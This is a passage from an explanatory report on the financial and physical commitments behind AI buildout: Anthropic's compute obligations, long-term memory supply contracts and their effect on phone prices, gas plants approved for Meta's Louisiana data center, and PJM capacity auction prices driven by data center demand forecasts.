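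Investors didn't punish the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially since Amodei published his legislative proposals in the same essay, but it is some evidence that a listed company can delay a training run without an immediate fall in its share price.

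The contracts create pressure more slowly, through revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due in the first year and far below the later average of $117 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would fall about $49 billion a year short in those later years, even if it had no other costs. Its contracts make sense only if the business keeps growing fast. Customers have made no matching promise and "can walk at any time," as Jeremy Kahn (2026) writes in the Fortune article *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

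Some of Anthropic's financing adds to this. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Broadcom's $42 billion of notes, which cover rent on Anthropic's chips, carry 9 percent interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A debt that compounds at 9 percent doubles in about eight years. So a manager who can easily postpone one training run may find it much harder to accept two years of flat sales. If customers keep moving to whichever lab has the best model, Anthropic has to train better models to avoid flat sales.

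It is hard to say how much of this pressure comes from the contracts. A lab with no long-term obligations would still lose customers if it fell behind. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That fear would remain without the contracts. The contracts add a minimum size for the business, since without them Anthropic could respond to a slowdown by shrinking.

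A decision to stop would be a harder test than six weeks. Amodei wrote in the November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build. It would still owe most of what it had promised, and would try to recover the money by serving its existing models or renting out its capacity. If Anthropic stopped alone, the most likely tenants would be its competitors, who could use the chips to train their own models. If every lab stopped, there would be far fewer tenants, and each company would have to pay much more of its exit cost itself.

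## Memory chips bought years ahead

The servers that AI labs rent need a lot of memory. Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's supply, and their factories also make the memory in phones, laptops and cars. During 2026, data center customers reserved much of this output for up to five years, and phones and computers became more expensive.

### Why AI memory displaces ordinary memory

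A processor does a computer's arithmetic, and memory chips hold the numbers it works on. DRAM chips hold data in use and lose it when the power goes off. NAND flash chips are slower but keep files when the power is off. AI needs a lot of DRAM because the processor must repeatedly read a model's weights as it produces an answer. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 500 gigabytes, which is about the combined DRAM of 60 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

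A memory's speed matters as much as its size, since an AI processor fed by ordinary DRAM would spend much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking DRAM chips and placing the stack right beside the processor, with thousands of connections between them.

HBM is made on the same silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM but uses them less efficiently. According to the Chinese trade report *三星李在镕飞赴旧金山密会奥特曼* (钟, 2026), the HBM3E generation takes more than three times the wafer area of DDR5, the standard memory in new computers. If a factory that makes 100 units of ordinary memory moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM, it loses 20 units of ordinary memory and gains fewer than 7 of HBM.

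Manufacturers can't quickly make up the difference, because a new plant usually takes several years. It needs a cleanroom, a building with almost no dust in the air, and hundreds of machines, some of which have long waiting lists. Engineers then spend months tuning the process until most chips work. Until new plants open, any extra memory one buyer gets mostly reduces the supply left for others. In December 2025 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that the company was investing in cleanroom space and getting as much as it could from its existing plants, but he still expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026, according to a transcript published by MarketBeat (2025).

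### A letter of intent for 900,000 wafers

On October 1, 2025, Sam Altman met South Korea's president and the heads of Samsung and SK, the parent group of SK hynix, in Seoul. OpenAI (2025) then announced that the two manufacturers planned to expand production for Stargate, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". A wafer start is one blank wafer entering production.

TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* passed on an estimate that the 900,000 wafers OpenAI sought might equal 40 percent of all DRAM production. Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix shares leap after OpenAI taps Korea for chips* (2025) reported that SK put the demand at more than double the world's HBM capacity, and that SK hynix's shares rose 12 percent. However, a South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI was seeking the wafers in 2029, according to The Express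 Tribune (2025). Comparing demand in 2029 with output in 2025 overstates the share, because manufacturers will have added capacity by 2029.

OpenAI had not agreed to buy anything. SK Group described its document as a letter of intent, under which SK hynix would prepare to meet demand of "up to" 900,000 wafers, and OpenAI left the details for later. More than a year later, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) still described the number as a production target, not a binding order. Altman had just visited Korea again to meet Samsung and SK, but TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* found that no one had announced a new memory deal. So the letters apparently never became binding, at least in public. OpenAI can still get much of its memory indirectly, because companies such as Nvidia buy HBM and sell it as part of their own systems.

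The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* (2026) argues that the letters reshaped the market anyway. DRAM prices surged after the signing. In December 2025 Micron closed Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer memory brand, citing AI demand. If the letters caused this, an announcement near the bottom of the ladder led other companies to make firm decisions.

The letters were probably a small part of the cause, though the timing fits. In the spring of 2026, The Deep Dive thought the demand behind them was unraveling, since OpenAI and Oracle had dropped an expansion of their data center in Abilene, Texas. But by November, Samsung had sold all the HBM it could make in 2027, and SK hynix said customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. Buyers often inflate their orders in a shortage, so real demand may be lower. Even so, demand on this scale from many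 customers would have caused a shortage without OpenAI's letters, though perhaps a little later.

### From handshakes to take-or-pay

At a conference in August 2026, Mehrotra said that memory makers' old "long-term agreements" never deserved the name, because they ran for only 12 months and nobody could enforce them. *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes the binding contracts that replaced them. These are take-or-pay contracts with no exit clause, and most run until the end of 2030.

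Micron signed its first five-year agreement of this kind by March 2026, according to MarketBeat (2026), and had 16 by June. Four of the customers were very large companies, which Fortune (2026) identified as hyperscalers. Three were medium-sized, and nine were smaller firms from the car industry. The 16 agreements cover about 20 percent of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its NAND, according to a summary of the company's results on the brokerage site moomoo. Customers put up $22 billion, including $18 billion in cash.

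Most of these agreements set a price floor and a price ceiling. In the largest, the ceiling for existing products is the market price of the second quarter of 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript* of Micron's June call with investors. If market prices rise above the ceiling, these customers don't pay the increase, and other buyers bid for the remaining supply. The floor protects Micron, and Mehrotra said that Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would be far higher at the floor than at any past peak.

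Micron's margins give a rough idea of how low the floor is. The company expected a gross margin of about 86 percent that summer, so goods that sold for $100 cost about $14 to make. Its best margin in the 2018 boom was about 61 percent. If the price of the same goods fell to $36, the margin would still be about 61 percent. The floor must therefore be well above $36, but it could still be around half the 2026 price.

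Samsung had signed five-year agreements with five large data center customers by the end of July and was close to agreement with five more (Wang, 2026, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*). By October it reportedly had such contracts for all of its HBM and 70 percent of its ordinary DRAM (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom*). SK hynix said its production through 2029 was effectively accounted for, but Jie notes that this includes volumes still under negotiation.

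In July, a South Korean presidential adviser announced $950 billion of memory and chip deals with American companies, the largest figure of the year but among the least binding commitments. Gulf News' *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* (2026) breaks this down into a planned five-year agreement for SK hynix to supply $750 billion of memory to Nvidia and others, and a $200 billion memorandum of understanding between Samsung and Broadcom. The parties had agreed to "pursue cooperation", which is closer to a letter of intent than to Micron's contracts.

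### Fewer cheap phones

Gangwar (2026) reported the latest forecasts from the market research firm IDC in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, an Android Authority article of December 3. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity. Some of those agreements are with carmakers' suppliers and other ordinary customers, so AI's share of the half is unclear. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. It expects sales of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

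These are forecasts, and IDC changes them often. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million cheap phones, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). In the other direction, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a steeper fall in total shipments this year than the 14 percent IDC now expects. But shipments have already fallen. In the third quarter of 2026 they were 22 percent lower than a year earlier, the largest drop on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

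People who buy the cheapest phones bear most of the burden. IDC expects manufacturers to ship 314 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025, with shipments of phones under $200 falling by 353 million. Shipments of phones above $200 would therefore rise by about 39 million, although some of these would be last year's cheap models at a higher price. Apple's shipments are expected to fall only 2.8 percent in 2027, compared with 15.8 percent for Android phones.

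The rise in the average price overstates how much more any one buyer pays. 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) notes that the average rises partly because cheap phones make up a smaller share of sales. IDC's figures imply that the average phone cost about $455 in 2025. If phones under $200 sold for an average of $130, cutting their share of the market from 42 to 19 percent would raise the overall average to about $585 even if every model kept its price. That would be more than half of the expected rise to $682. Still, someone with $150 to spend may be worse off if a cheap model disappears than if its price rises.

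By the same figures, buyers worldwide will spend about 13 percent more on phones in 2027 than in 2025 but get 25 percent fewer phones. Much of the extra money goes to the memory makers and their shareholders. AI companies also pay high prices for memory, and TechRadar lists rising memory costs among the reasons Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in one quarter.

No government decided that data centers should get this memory instead of cheap phones. South Korea's government came closest to seeing the whole market, since its president attended the 2025 signing and led the talks in July 2026, but it was promoting the country's chip exports and AI industry. A cloud company's managers had to judge whether they would have enough memory in 2029, and Micron's whether a five-year contract was worth more than the freedom to raise prices. Both could decide sensibly without considering phones.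 Altman did discuss the allocation publicly, saying on a podcast in October 2026 that it was "quite terrible" for so much of the world's DRAM to sit in personal computers. His remark drew a large backlash.

### Do high prices fix the shortage?

Many economists would reply that this is how a market should work. When memory is scarce, a higher price moves it to the buyers who will pay most and rewards anyone who makes more of it. The harm also differs from the loss of New England's marshes, because much of it is a transfer rather than a loss to society as a whole. When a phone buyer pays $30 more for memory, a memory maker receives $30 more. On this view, a public vote on how to divide the world's DRAM would only slow the market's response.

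The last two memory cycles give this reply a good deal of support, because high prices brought more supply both times and the shortages ended in gluts. Prices climbed from 2016 to 2018 as cloud companies and phone makers bought more, manufacturers expanded, and prices fell sharply in 2019. Prices rose again during the pandemic. When demand for computers and phones then fell, the industry had far too much capacity, and Micron lost nearly $6 billion in its 2023 financial year.

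The gluts also come from separate decisions adding up. Suppose the world is short of memory by 10 percent, and each of three manufacturers decides to build enough to close the gap. Several years later, they have together added 30 percent. Each responded correctly to the same price, but none could see the total in time. After a crash they all cut investment, which helps cause the next shortage.

With this in mind, memory makers invested cautiously in 2026 relative to their profits. Micron's chief executive said the company was investing at record levels, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. Its planned capital spending for the year was about $27 billion, slightly below what analysts expected, which S&P Global (2026) read as a sign of more disciplined investment. Yet Micron expected $50 billion of revenue in its final quarter, which at an 86 percent gross margin means $43 billion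 of gross profit, far more than it would invest all year. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because plants take time to build even with ample money. But the market has few sellers, with Samsung and SK hynix together taking about 64 percent of DRAM revenue, so each seller gains if the shortage lasts.

The new take-or-pay contracts should make manufacturers more willing to expand, which could eventually mean more memory for everyone. In earlier cycles, a manufacturer that expanded bore the cost of a glut because its customers could stop buying. Now customers bear much of that cost until 2030.

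There is less reason to think that prices send memory where it does the most good. Prices depend on what buyers are able to pay, so a family choosing its first smartphone has very little influence compared with a hyperscaler. They also reflect what AI companies expect to earn years from now, because the companies are borrowing and building on that expectation. If the companies turn out to be wrong, prices will correct the mistake only after memory has been diverted for several years.

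### What comes back when new plants open

IDC expects the shortage to ease in the second half of 2028, but Gangwar mentions industry sources who think it could last until 2029 or 2030. New capacity will probably go to AI and other servers first. IDC predicts that phone shipments will recover to 982 million in 2028, according to 凤凰网, regaining only 29 million of the 314 million lost. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound even if AI demand cools.

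Memory is physically easier to redirect than most of what AI companies are buying. A plant that makes DRAM for HBM can go back to making ordinary DRAM, including memory for phones, without much rebuilding, whereas a gas turbine can only make electricity. Switching back won't make up for the time people went without a phone in 2027, and some manufacturers of cheap phones may go out of business before then.

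The contracts have more effect on who pays for a change of course than on whether one is possible. If AI demand collapsed in 2028, the hyperscalers would still owe Micron for two more years of memory. They could put it in servers they no longer needed, or resell it at a loss, which would make phones cheaper.

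## Gas plants for Meta's data center in Louisiana

Meta is building its largest data center in Richland Parish, a poor rural county in northeastern Louisiana. When it announced the campus, called Hyperion, in December 2024, it promised a $10 billion investment and 500 permanent jobs (Fortune, 2025). Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, planned three gas-fired power plants to supply the campus, but by April 2026 it wanted to build ten.

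The Louisiana Public Service Commission, made up of five elected officials, decides which plants Entergy may build and what it may charge. Once the commission approves a plant, Entergy can normally recover the cost from its customers over several decades, along with a profit for shareholders. Households and factories that have no contract with Meta can therefore end up paying for plants built to serve its data center.

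### The question before the commission

Entergy applied in October 2024 to build three 754-megawatt gas plants, totaling 2,262 megawatts, and a high-voltage transmission line about 60 miles long. The Lens, a New Orleans news site, put the cost of the plants at $3.2 billion and the line at $550 million.

Before the commissioners met on August 20, 2025, Entergy negotiated a settlement with the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) described the remaining issue as a policy question, "whether the LPSC should certify the necessary resources" to serve a customer that could transform the local economy. The commissioners had to decide whether the plants and the line were in the public interest under the settlement's conditions. They approved the settlement 4 to 1, with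 Davante Lewis against, two months earlier than planned, according to RTO Insider's *Louisiana PSC Approves 3 Controversial Gas Plants Ahead of Schedule*.

The settlement expressly withheld approval of the power contract between Entergy and Meta. Dana Shelton, a lawyer for the commission's staff, saw this as an advantage because the commissioners could still penalize Entergy if it managed the contract badly. But the commissioners therefore approved the plants without approving the deal that was supposed to pay for them. The settlement also left other matters for later, including any extra power Entergy would have to buy for Meta. It did not address what Meta would use the computers for or how much AI infrastructure there should be.

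Entergy also skipped two of the usual checks. It didn't invite competing bids to supply the power, and the commissioners voted before the judge who had heard the evidence could write a recommendation. In the transcript published by the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025), Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, said that bidding would have added a year and that Meta needed power quickly. Entergy had some evidence on price, since a sister company in Texas had recently chosen among three bidders for the same kind of equipment. Hand also said that Entergy would have asked the commissioners to approve the settlement whatever the judge recommended.

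The public could see only part of the case. The plan for spreading Meta's payments over time is under seal, and one part of it is open only to lawyers. Reports on Meta's electricity use and bills go only to the commission's staff. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn’t Want Louisianans to Know How Expensive this Gas Project* objected that Entergy had also blacked out cost figures. Parties to the case could read many of the confidential papers if they signed an agreement, and they sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information, so the case received a good deal of scrutiny that ordinary customers couldn't follow.

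Opponents included environmental and consumer groups and some of Entergy's industrial customers. They argued that the other customers were taking on large risks for one company and that the commission was rushing. Entergy replied that delay might send the project to another state. Hand estimated that a typical monthly bill would rise or fall by about a dollar.

Commissioner Foster Campbell, who represented the area, spoke mostly about poverty. One nearby parish had lost 21 percent of its people in ten years. Campbell had voted for stadiums in New Orleans and Lafayette, and now asked colleagues from the south to return the favor. Lindblom would have seen this as an ordinary way for people with different aims to reach agreement, and it worked without anyone having to form a view on AI.

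### Fifteen years of payments for thirty-year plants

Meta's power contract runs for 15 years, until 2041. If Entergy pays off the plants' $3.2 billion cost evenly over 30 years, it will pay about $107 million a year, and $1.6 billion will remain unpaid after 15 years. Hand described this more favorably, telling the commissioners that if Meta left, Louisiana would have "half paid for generators."

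That calculation leaves out the return that Entergy earns on the unpaid balance. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, pointed out that a plant's yearly charge starts high and falls as the balance shrinks. If the return is 7 percent, the charge would be $331 million in the first year ($107 million plus 7 percent of $3.2 billion) and $219 million in the sixteenth. The first 15 years would cost about $4.2 billion and the last 15 about $2.5 billion. Meta would pay about 63 percent of the total while paying off half of the original cost, which is better for other customers than an even split.

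If Meta doesn't renew, Entergy Louisiana's customers will pay the remaining $2.5 billion, because the settlement treats the plants as resources for all of them. Split equally among the roughly 1.1 million customers, the sixteenth year's charge would be about $17 a month each. In practice, factories would pay much of it, and customers would get the plants' electricity in return.

The main dispute is over how much that electricity will be worth in 2041. Entergy expects to need new plants by then anyway. Its planners had already tentatively scheduled four gas units for 2041 to 2044, two of them of the same type as Meta's. Hand added that about 27,000 megawatts of gas capacity in the wider region would be old by 2041, some of it over 55 years. If Entergy does need the power, taking over a half-paid plant is probably cheaper than building a new one. But if it doesn't, customers will be left with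 stranded costs, the unpaid part of an asset that nobody needs. Cathy Kunkel, a consultant for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, warned of this in testimony that the institute summarized.

Entergy's argument is fairly convincing for three plants but much weaker for ten. Entergy's own plan had room for only four units in those years, and the regional figure covers many other utilities across all or part of four states.

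### What protects other customers

The protections look solid during the 15 years. Meta owes a minimum bill that covers the full cost of the three plants, including overruns, and the extra power Entergy buys for it. Meta pays directly for the substations and lines that serve only its campus. Its parent company, Meta Platforms, guarantees these obligations, and the commission can bar Entergy from recovering wasted money.

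If Meta leaves early, it owes a termination fee, which Sisung said would reimburse the plants' originally projected cost. The fee doesn't rise if the plants cost more. When Lewis asked why not, Sisung said Entergy had tried to get Meta to agree to that and failed. Shelton said customers would lose out only if the plants went over budget and Meta also left early, and hoped that both were unlikely. Fifteen months later, one of the plants was over its original budget (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*).

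Other customers have much less protection after year 15. Entergy will set aside some of Meta's payments and use them later to hold down those customers' rates. If this reserve runs out, the settlement lets Entergy ask the commission to make up the shortfall "dollar-for-dollar" from rates. The schedule is in the sealed part of the settlement, so outsiders can't tell how long the reserve should last. The settlement requires Entergy to find out whether Meta will renew before proposing any new plant that depends on Meta staying past 2041.

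### A four-year lease

Beignet Investor, a company formed on the day of the vote, became the new parent of Laidley, the Meta subsidiary that is building the campus and is Entergy's customer. Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing opponents of the plants, said that Meta had not disclosed the planned change in ownership to the commission and would own only 20 percent of the new parent.

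Meta described the arrangement publicly in October 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own the other 80 percent of a joint venture to develop the campus for about $27 billion. Meta will rent the finished buildings for an initial four years, with options to extend. It also gave the joint venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. For example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the campus were worth $12 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe the $8 billion difference, up to a cap.

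| Commitment | Who bears it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of the buildings | Meta | Four years, with options to extend |
| Guarantee of the buildings' value | Meta, up to a cap | First 16 years of operation |
| Electricity contract | Laidley, with a guarantee from Meta Platforms | 15 years |
| Three gas plants | Entergy and its customers | About 30 years on the books, often longer in use |

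Ending the lease after four years could trigger the guarantee, and Laidley would still owe Entergy the minimum bill or the termination fee.

The investors who financed the buildings received a promise about the campus's value if Meta leaves. The public version of the settlement gives electricity customers no such promise about the power plants after 2041. Customers will take over the plants at whatever value the plants have then.

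In January 2026, Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026) asked the commission to examine the deal. One concern was whether Meta Platforms still guaranteed the electricity contract. Selling most of a subsidiary shouldn't by itself cancel a parent company's guarantee, but the details matter, and an inquiry could have settled the question with little effort. In February, the commission declined to open one, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

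### From three plants to ten

In April 2026 Entergy applied to build seven more plants of the same size for an expansion of the campus. The ten plants would together have a capacity of 7,540 megawatts, six times the peak demand of New Orleans, according to *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks* (Arbaje, 2026). Paul Arbaje is an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed both applications.

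S&P Global reports that the seven plants would cost $12.9 billion, or about $1.8 billion each, compared with $1.1 billion for each of the first three. If Meta's payments for all ten plants covered 15 years of a 30-year life, about $8 billion would still be unpaid when the payments ended, compared with $1.6 billion for the first three alone. Entergy also raised its four-year spending plan by $14 billion to $57 billion, mainly because of Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* (2026).

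The second case has moved faster than the first. In December 2025 the commission adopted a rule, known as the Lightning Directive, to speed up approvals for data centers. Development Docket's *Louisiana Regulators Vote 4-1* (2026), a digest of local newspapers, reports that the commissioners then let Entergy's new application go ahead without a judge's recommendation. They had bypassed the judge eight months earlier as an exception for one urgent project, and the practice was becoming routine.

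A judge, who still had a role in deciding what evidence the parties could demand, ordered Meta to back up its claims about investment, permanent jobs and electricity demand. The commissioners rejected the order 3 to 1 on August 12 (McEwen 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*).

IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) estimates that the campus will draw about four times New Orleans' peak demand, while the ten plants could supply six times that peak. Entergy needs some spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance, but without Meta's demand data the public can't judge whether it needs that much.

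The day before that vote, *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that Hand had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions, in matters involving Meta and the carmaker Hyundai. The commissioners may have agreed with every word, but customers rely on them to check Entergy's proposals, and that check is harder to trust when Entergy helps write the decisions.

Other opponents have gone to court. Landowners are suing the commission over its faster approvals and say that Entergy has threatened to use eminent domain, the power to take private land for public purposes, to build power lines for Meta (Hawkins, *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines*, November 2026). At the start of December, groups asked a judge to block the commissioners' December 16 vote on the seven plants (Hawkins, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, 2026).

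### Did anyone see the whole project?

The commissioners had some warning that the project would grow. At the August 2025 meeting, Lewis said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spoken of 5 gigawatts at the site. Hand replied that Entergy was planning for the 2.2 gigawatts that Meta's computers could then use. That was a proper answer for the application under review, but it meant the commissioners ruled on three plants without ever comparing ten plants with none.

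Even so, the decision was made openly. The first vote followed a three-day hearing, and the commissioners described it as historic. Hand contrasted this with Virginia, where data centers had arrived in about fifty smaller additions and officials were struggling to regain control. He had a point, because a single enormous customer forces a regulator to ask who will pay for its power plants, while fifty medium-sized customers might not.

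The first approval also gave the commissioners more leverage over the second. In 2025 Meta could credibly threaten to take the whole project to another state. By 2026 it had a large campus under construction, so leaving had become more expensive. The commissioners could use this to demand better terms, such as a termination fee that rises with costs or some protection after the contract ends. Their leverage is limited because Meta could still build the expansion elsewhere, and they gave up some of it when they dropped the demand for Meta's data.

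### A firmer commitment to gas than to AI

The Louisiana plants mainly commit capacity, one of the three parts of an AI trajectory. They make it possible to run one of the largest data centers in the world, and the minimum bill gives Meta a strong reason to keep using it for 15 years. The plants hardly constrain what Meta uses the data center for, and they don't commit the company to any particular kind of AI. Meta could train new models there, run existing ones or choose advertisements for Facebook, and its bill from Entergy would be the same.

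The project is a weaker commitment to AI capacity than to gas. The chips will be obsolete long before 2041, and Meta may leave when its contract ends, but the plants can keep running for decades after that, supplying whoever needs electricity. Kunkel expects them to tie residents to a volatile fuel market, and Sisung acknowledged that demand on this scale might raise gas prices for everyone. The settlement approved the three gas plants outright. It also allows for 1,500 megawatts of solar power for Meta, but it approved no particular solar project.

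## Demand forecasts and capacity prices on the PJM power grid

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. It balances supply and demand, runs the wholesale electricity market and plans new transmission lines, but it owns no power plants. The commissioners in Louisiana could see that one customer wanted the power plants, whereas on PJM's grid hundreds of data centers draw on the same plants and about 67 million people share the cost.

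PJM also has to keep a running total of how much electricity it expects the region to need, whereas nobody added up the marshes lost on the New England coast. Much of the growth in PJM's total comes from data centers that have not been built yet, and some of them may never be.

### From a developer's request to an auction price

Besides electricity, PJM buys capacity, a promise to have a power plant available in a particular year. It buys most capacity in an auction that normally takes place three years ahead, though the latest took place about 23 months ahead.

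*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains how a data center enters the demand forecast. Suppose a developer asks its local utility for 1,000 megawatts in 2028. The utility estimates how much of that demand will appear, and when, and reports the estimate to PJM as a large load adjustment. PJM's staff forecast ordinary demand with statistical models that use weather, economic growth, appliances and electric cars. They then check the utilities' adjustments and add any of that demand the models have missed. Most forecast data center demand enters this way, so the regional total depends heavily on estimates from utilities that each know only their own territory.

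PJM then calculates how much capacity it needs so that shortages cut off customers no more than about once in ten years. For June 2028 to May 2029, it multiplied the forecast peak by 0.9401, so the developer's 1,000 megawatts became 940 megawatts of capacity to buy. The multiplier is below 1, even though PJM wants spare plants, because PJM counts only the output it can rely on from each plant in the riskiest hours, rather than its full output.

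In the auction, plant owners offer capacity and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. PJM sets the demand curve itself, with a high price when supply falls short of the requirement and a lower price when supply is plentiful. Every accepted plant, old or new, normally receives the same price. Utilities and other retail suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

PJM also uses the forecast to plan transmission. If it expects demand to overload a line in 2032, it can order an upgrade that customers will pay for over decades. A capacity purchase covers only one year, so a forecast that is too high can burden customers for longer through a transmission upgrade than through a capacity auction.

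### Five auctions

The prices below are in dollars per megawatt-day, the cost of having one megawatt available for one day. They come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), which also contains simulations of what the price would have been without a temporary cap.

| Delivery year | Price | Simulated price without the temporary cap | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No temporary cap | $2.2 billion |
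| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No temporary cap | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion |

At $325 per megawatt-day, one megawatt of capacity costs about $119,000 a year. The increase looks especially steep because it starts from an unusually low price. For comparison, the 2018/19 price was $164.77.

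After the first jump, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power. S&P Global (2025) reported that in April 2025 FERC approved a settlement that capped prices at about $325 and set a floor of about $175 for two auctions. In January 2026 the White House and the region's governors called for two more years of the cap, and PJM's board agreed.

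All three capped auctions ended at the cap. PJM estimates that customers would have paid $13.3 billion more in the latest one without the cap. But the cap didn't add any power plants, and the last two auctions were the first to buy too little capacity for the region. In July 2026 PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than it wanted, a shortfall of about 4 percent. PJM (2026) stressed that this does not necessarily mean blackouts. It will have a reserve of 14.7 percent above peak demand, compared with a target of 20 percent.

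### How much of the increase data centers caused

PJM's independent market monitor estimates how much data centers add to capacity payments by rerunning each auction without their existing and forecast demand. For 2028/29 the difference was $6.3 billion, or 38 percent of total payments, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions it was $29.4 billion, or 46 percent.

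Lahvis and colleagues show that in the 2026/27 auction, large new loads, mostly data centers, raised the amount of capacity PJM bought by 0.7 percent and its total payments by 82 percent. Almost all the extra money went to plants that PJM would have paid anyway. This resembles the earlier example of a shared grid that can absorb 30 projects without harm but not a 31st.

Data centers were only one cause. The monitor's figures imply that the 2025/26 auction would have cost about $5.4 billion without them, still more than twice the previous year's total. PJM had also changed how much capacity it credits to each plant, which reduced the supply it counted. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mostly blame PJM's auction design and its models of supply and demand. They reconstructed PJM's main model and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between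 2025 and 2027.

Both accounts could be right, because such estimates can overlap. Suppose a grid has 4 gigawatts to spare, data centers take 3, and a modeling error understates the spare capacity by another 3. Neither would cause a shortage alone, but together they do. Removing either one would eliminate the whole price increase, so one analyst could attribute all of it to data centers and another could attribute all of it to the error. The monitor's $29.4 billion is best read as what customers would have saved without data centers, if nothing else had changed.

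Capacity made up only about 16 percent of PJM's $67 billion in wholesale electricity costs in 2025, according to Utility Dive. Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that the monitor put data centers' share of all wholesale costs at 9 percent for 2026 up to August.

### What one more gigawatt costs

On the demand curve that Lahvis and colleagues describe, the capacity price is at its maximum when supply is 99 percent of the requirement or less, and falls steadily to half the maximum at 101.5 percent. PJM put the normal maximum at about $550 per megawatt-day. In a simplified PJM that needs 150,000 megawatts of capacity and has exactly that much, the price would therefore be about $440, and a year's capacity would cost 150,000 × $440 × 365, or about $24.1 billion.

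If a utility adds one gigawatt to its forecast for a new data center, the requirement rises by 940 megawatts, supply drops to 99.4 percent of the requirement, and the price rises to about $508. The same plants then cost $27.8 billion, about $3.7 billion more than before. If the data center pays in proportion to its demand, its share is about $170 million. Other customers pay the rest of the increase, even if the data center never opens.

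The example assumes that a higher price attracts no extra supply. That was nearly true in July 2026. In PJM's simulation without the cap, the price rose by $230 but supply rose by only 77 megawatts, though PJM had to assume that owners would have made the same offers. The forecast affects the price much less if supply has time to respond. In a model described by S&P Global (2026), lowering the forecast by about 3 percent, or nearly 5 gigawatts, helped reduce near-term prices by $38. That is at most about $8 per gigawatt, or roughly $0.4 billion a year in the simplified market.

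When the price is already at the cap, another gigawatt of forecast demand doesn't raise it. Instead, the shortage grows by 940 megawatts, and customers face a higher risk of blackouts. Small corrections to the forecast also do little to lower the price. On the same curve, PJM would have had to cut its forecast by roughly 9 gigawatts before the July price fell below $325.

### Data centers that may never open

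A developer who wants one site can ask several utilities for power and build wherever it can get power first. Suppose a developer asks four utilities to supply the same one-gigawatt campus. If each utility thinks it has an even chance of winning the project and reports half a gigawatt, the regional forecast includes 2 gigawatts for a campus that will use 1, even though each utility made a reasonable guess about its own customer. RTO Insider reported a warning that most current requests to utilities may never receive power.

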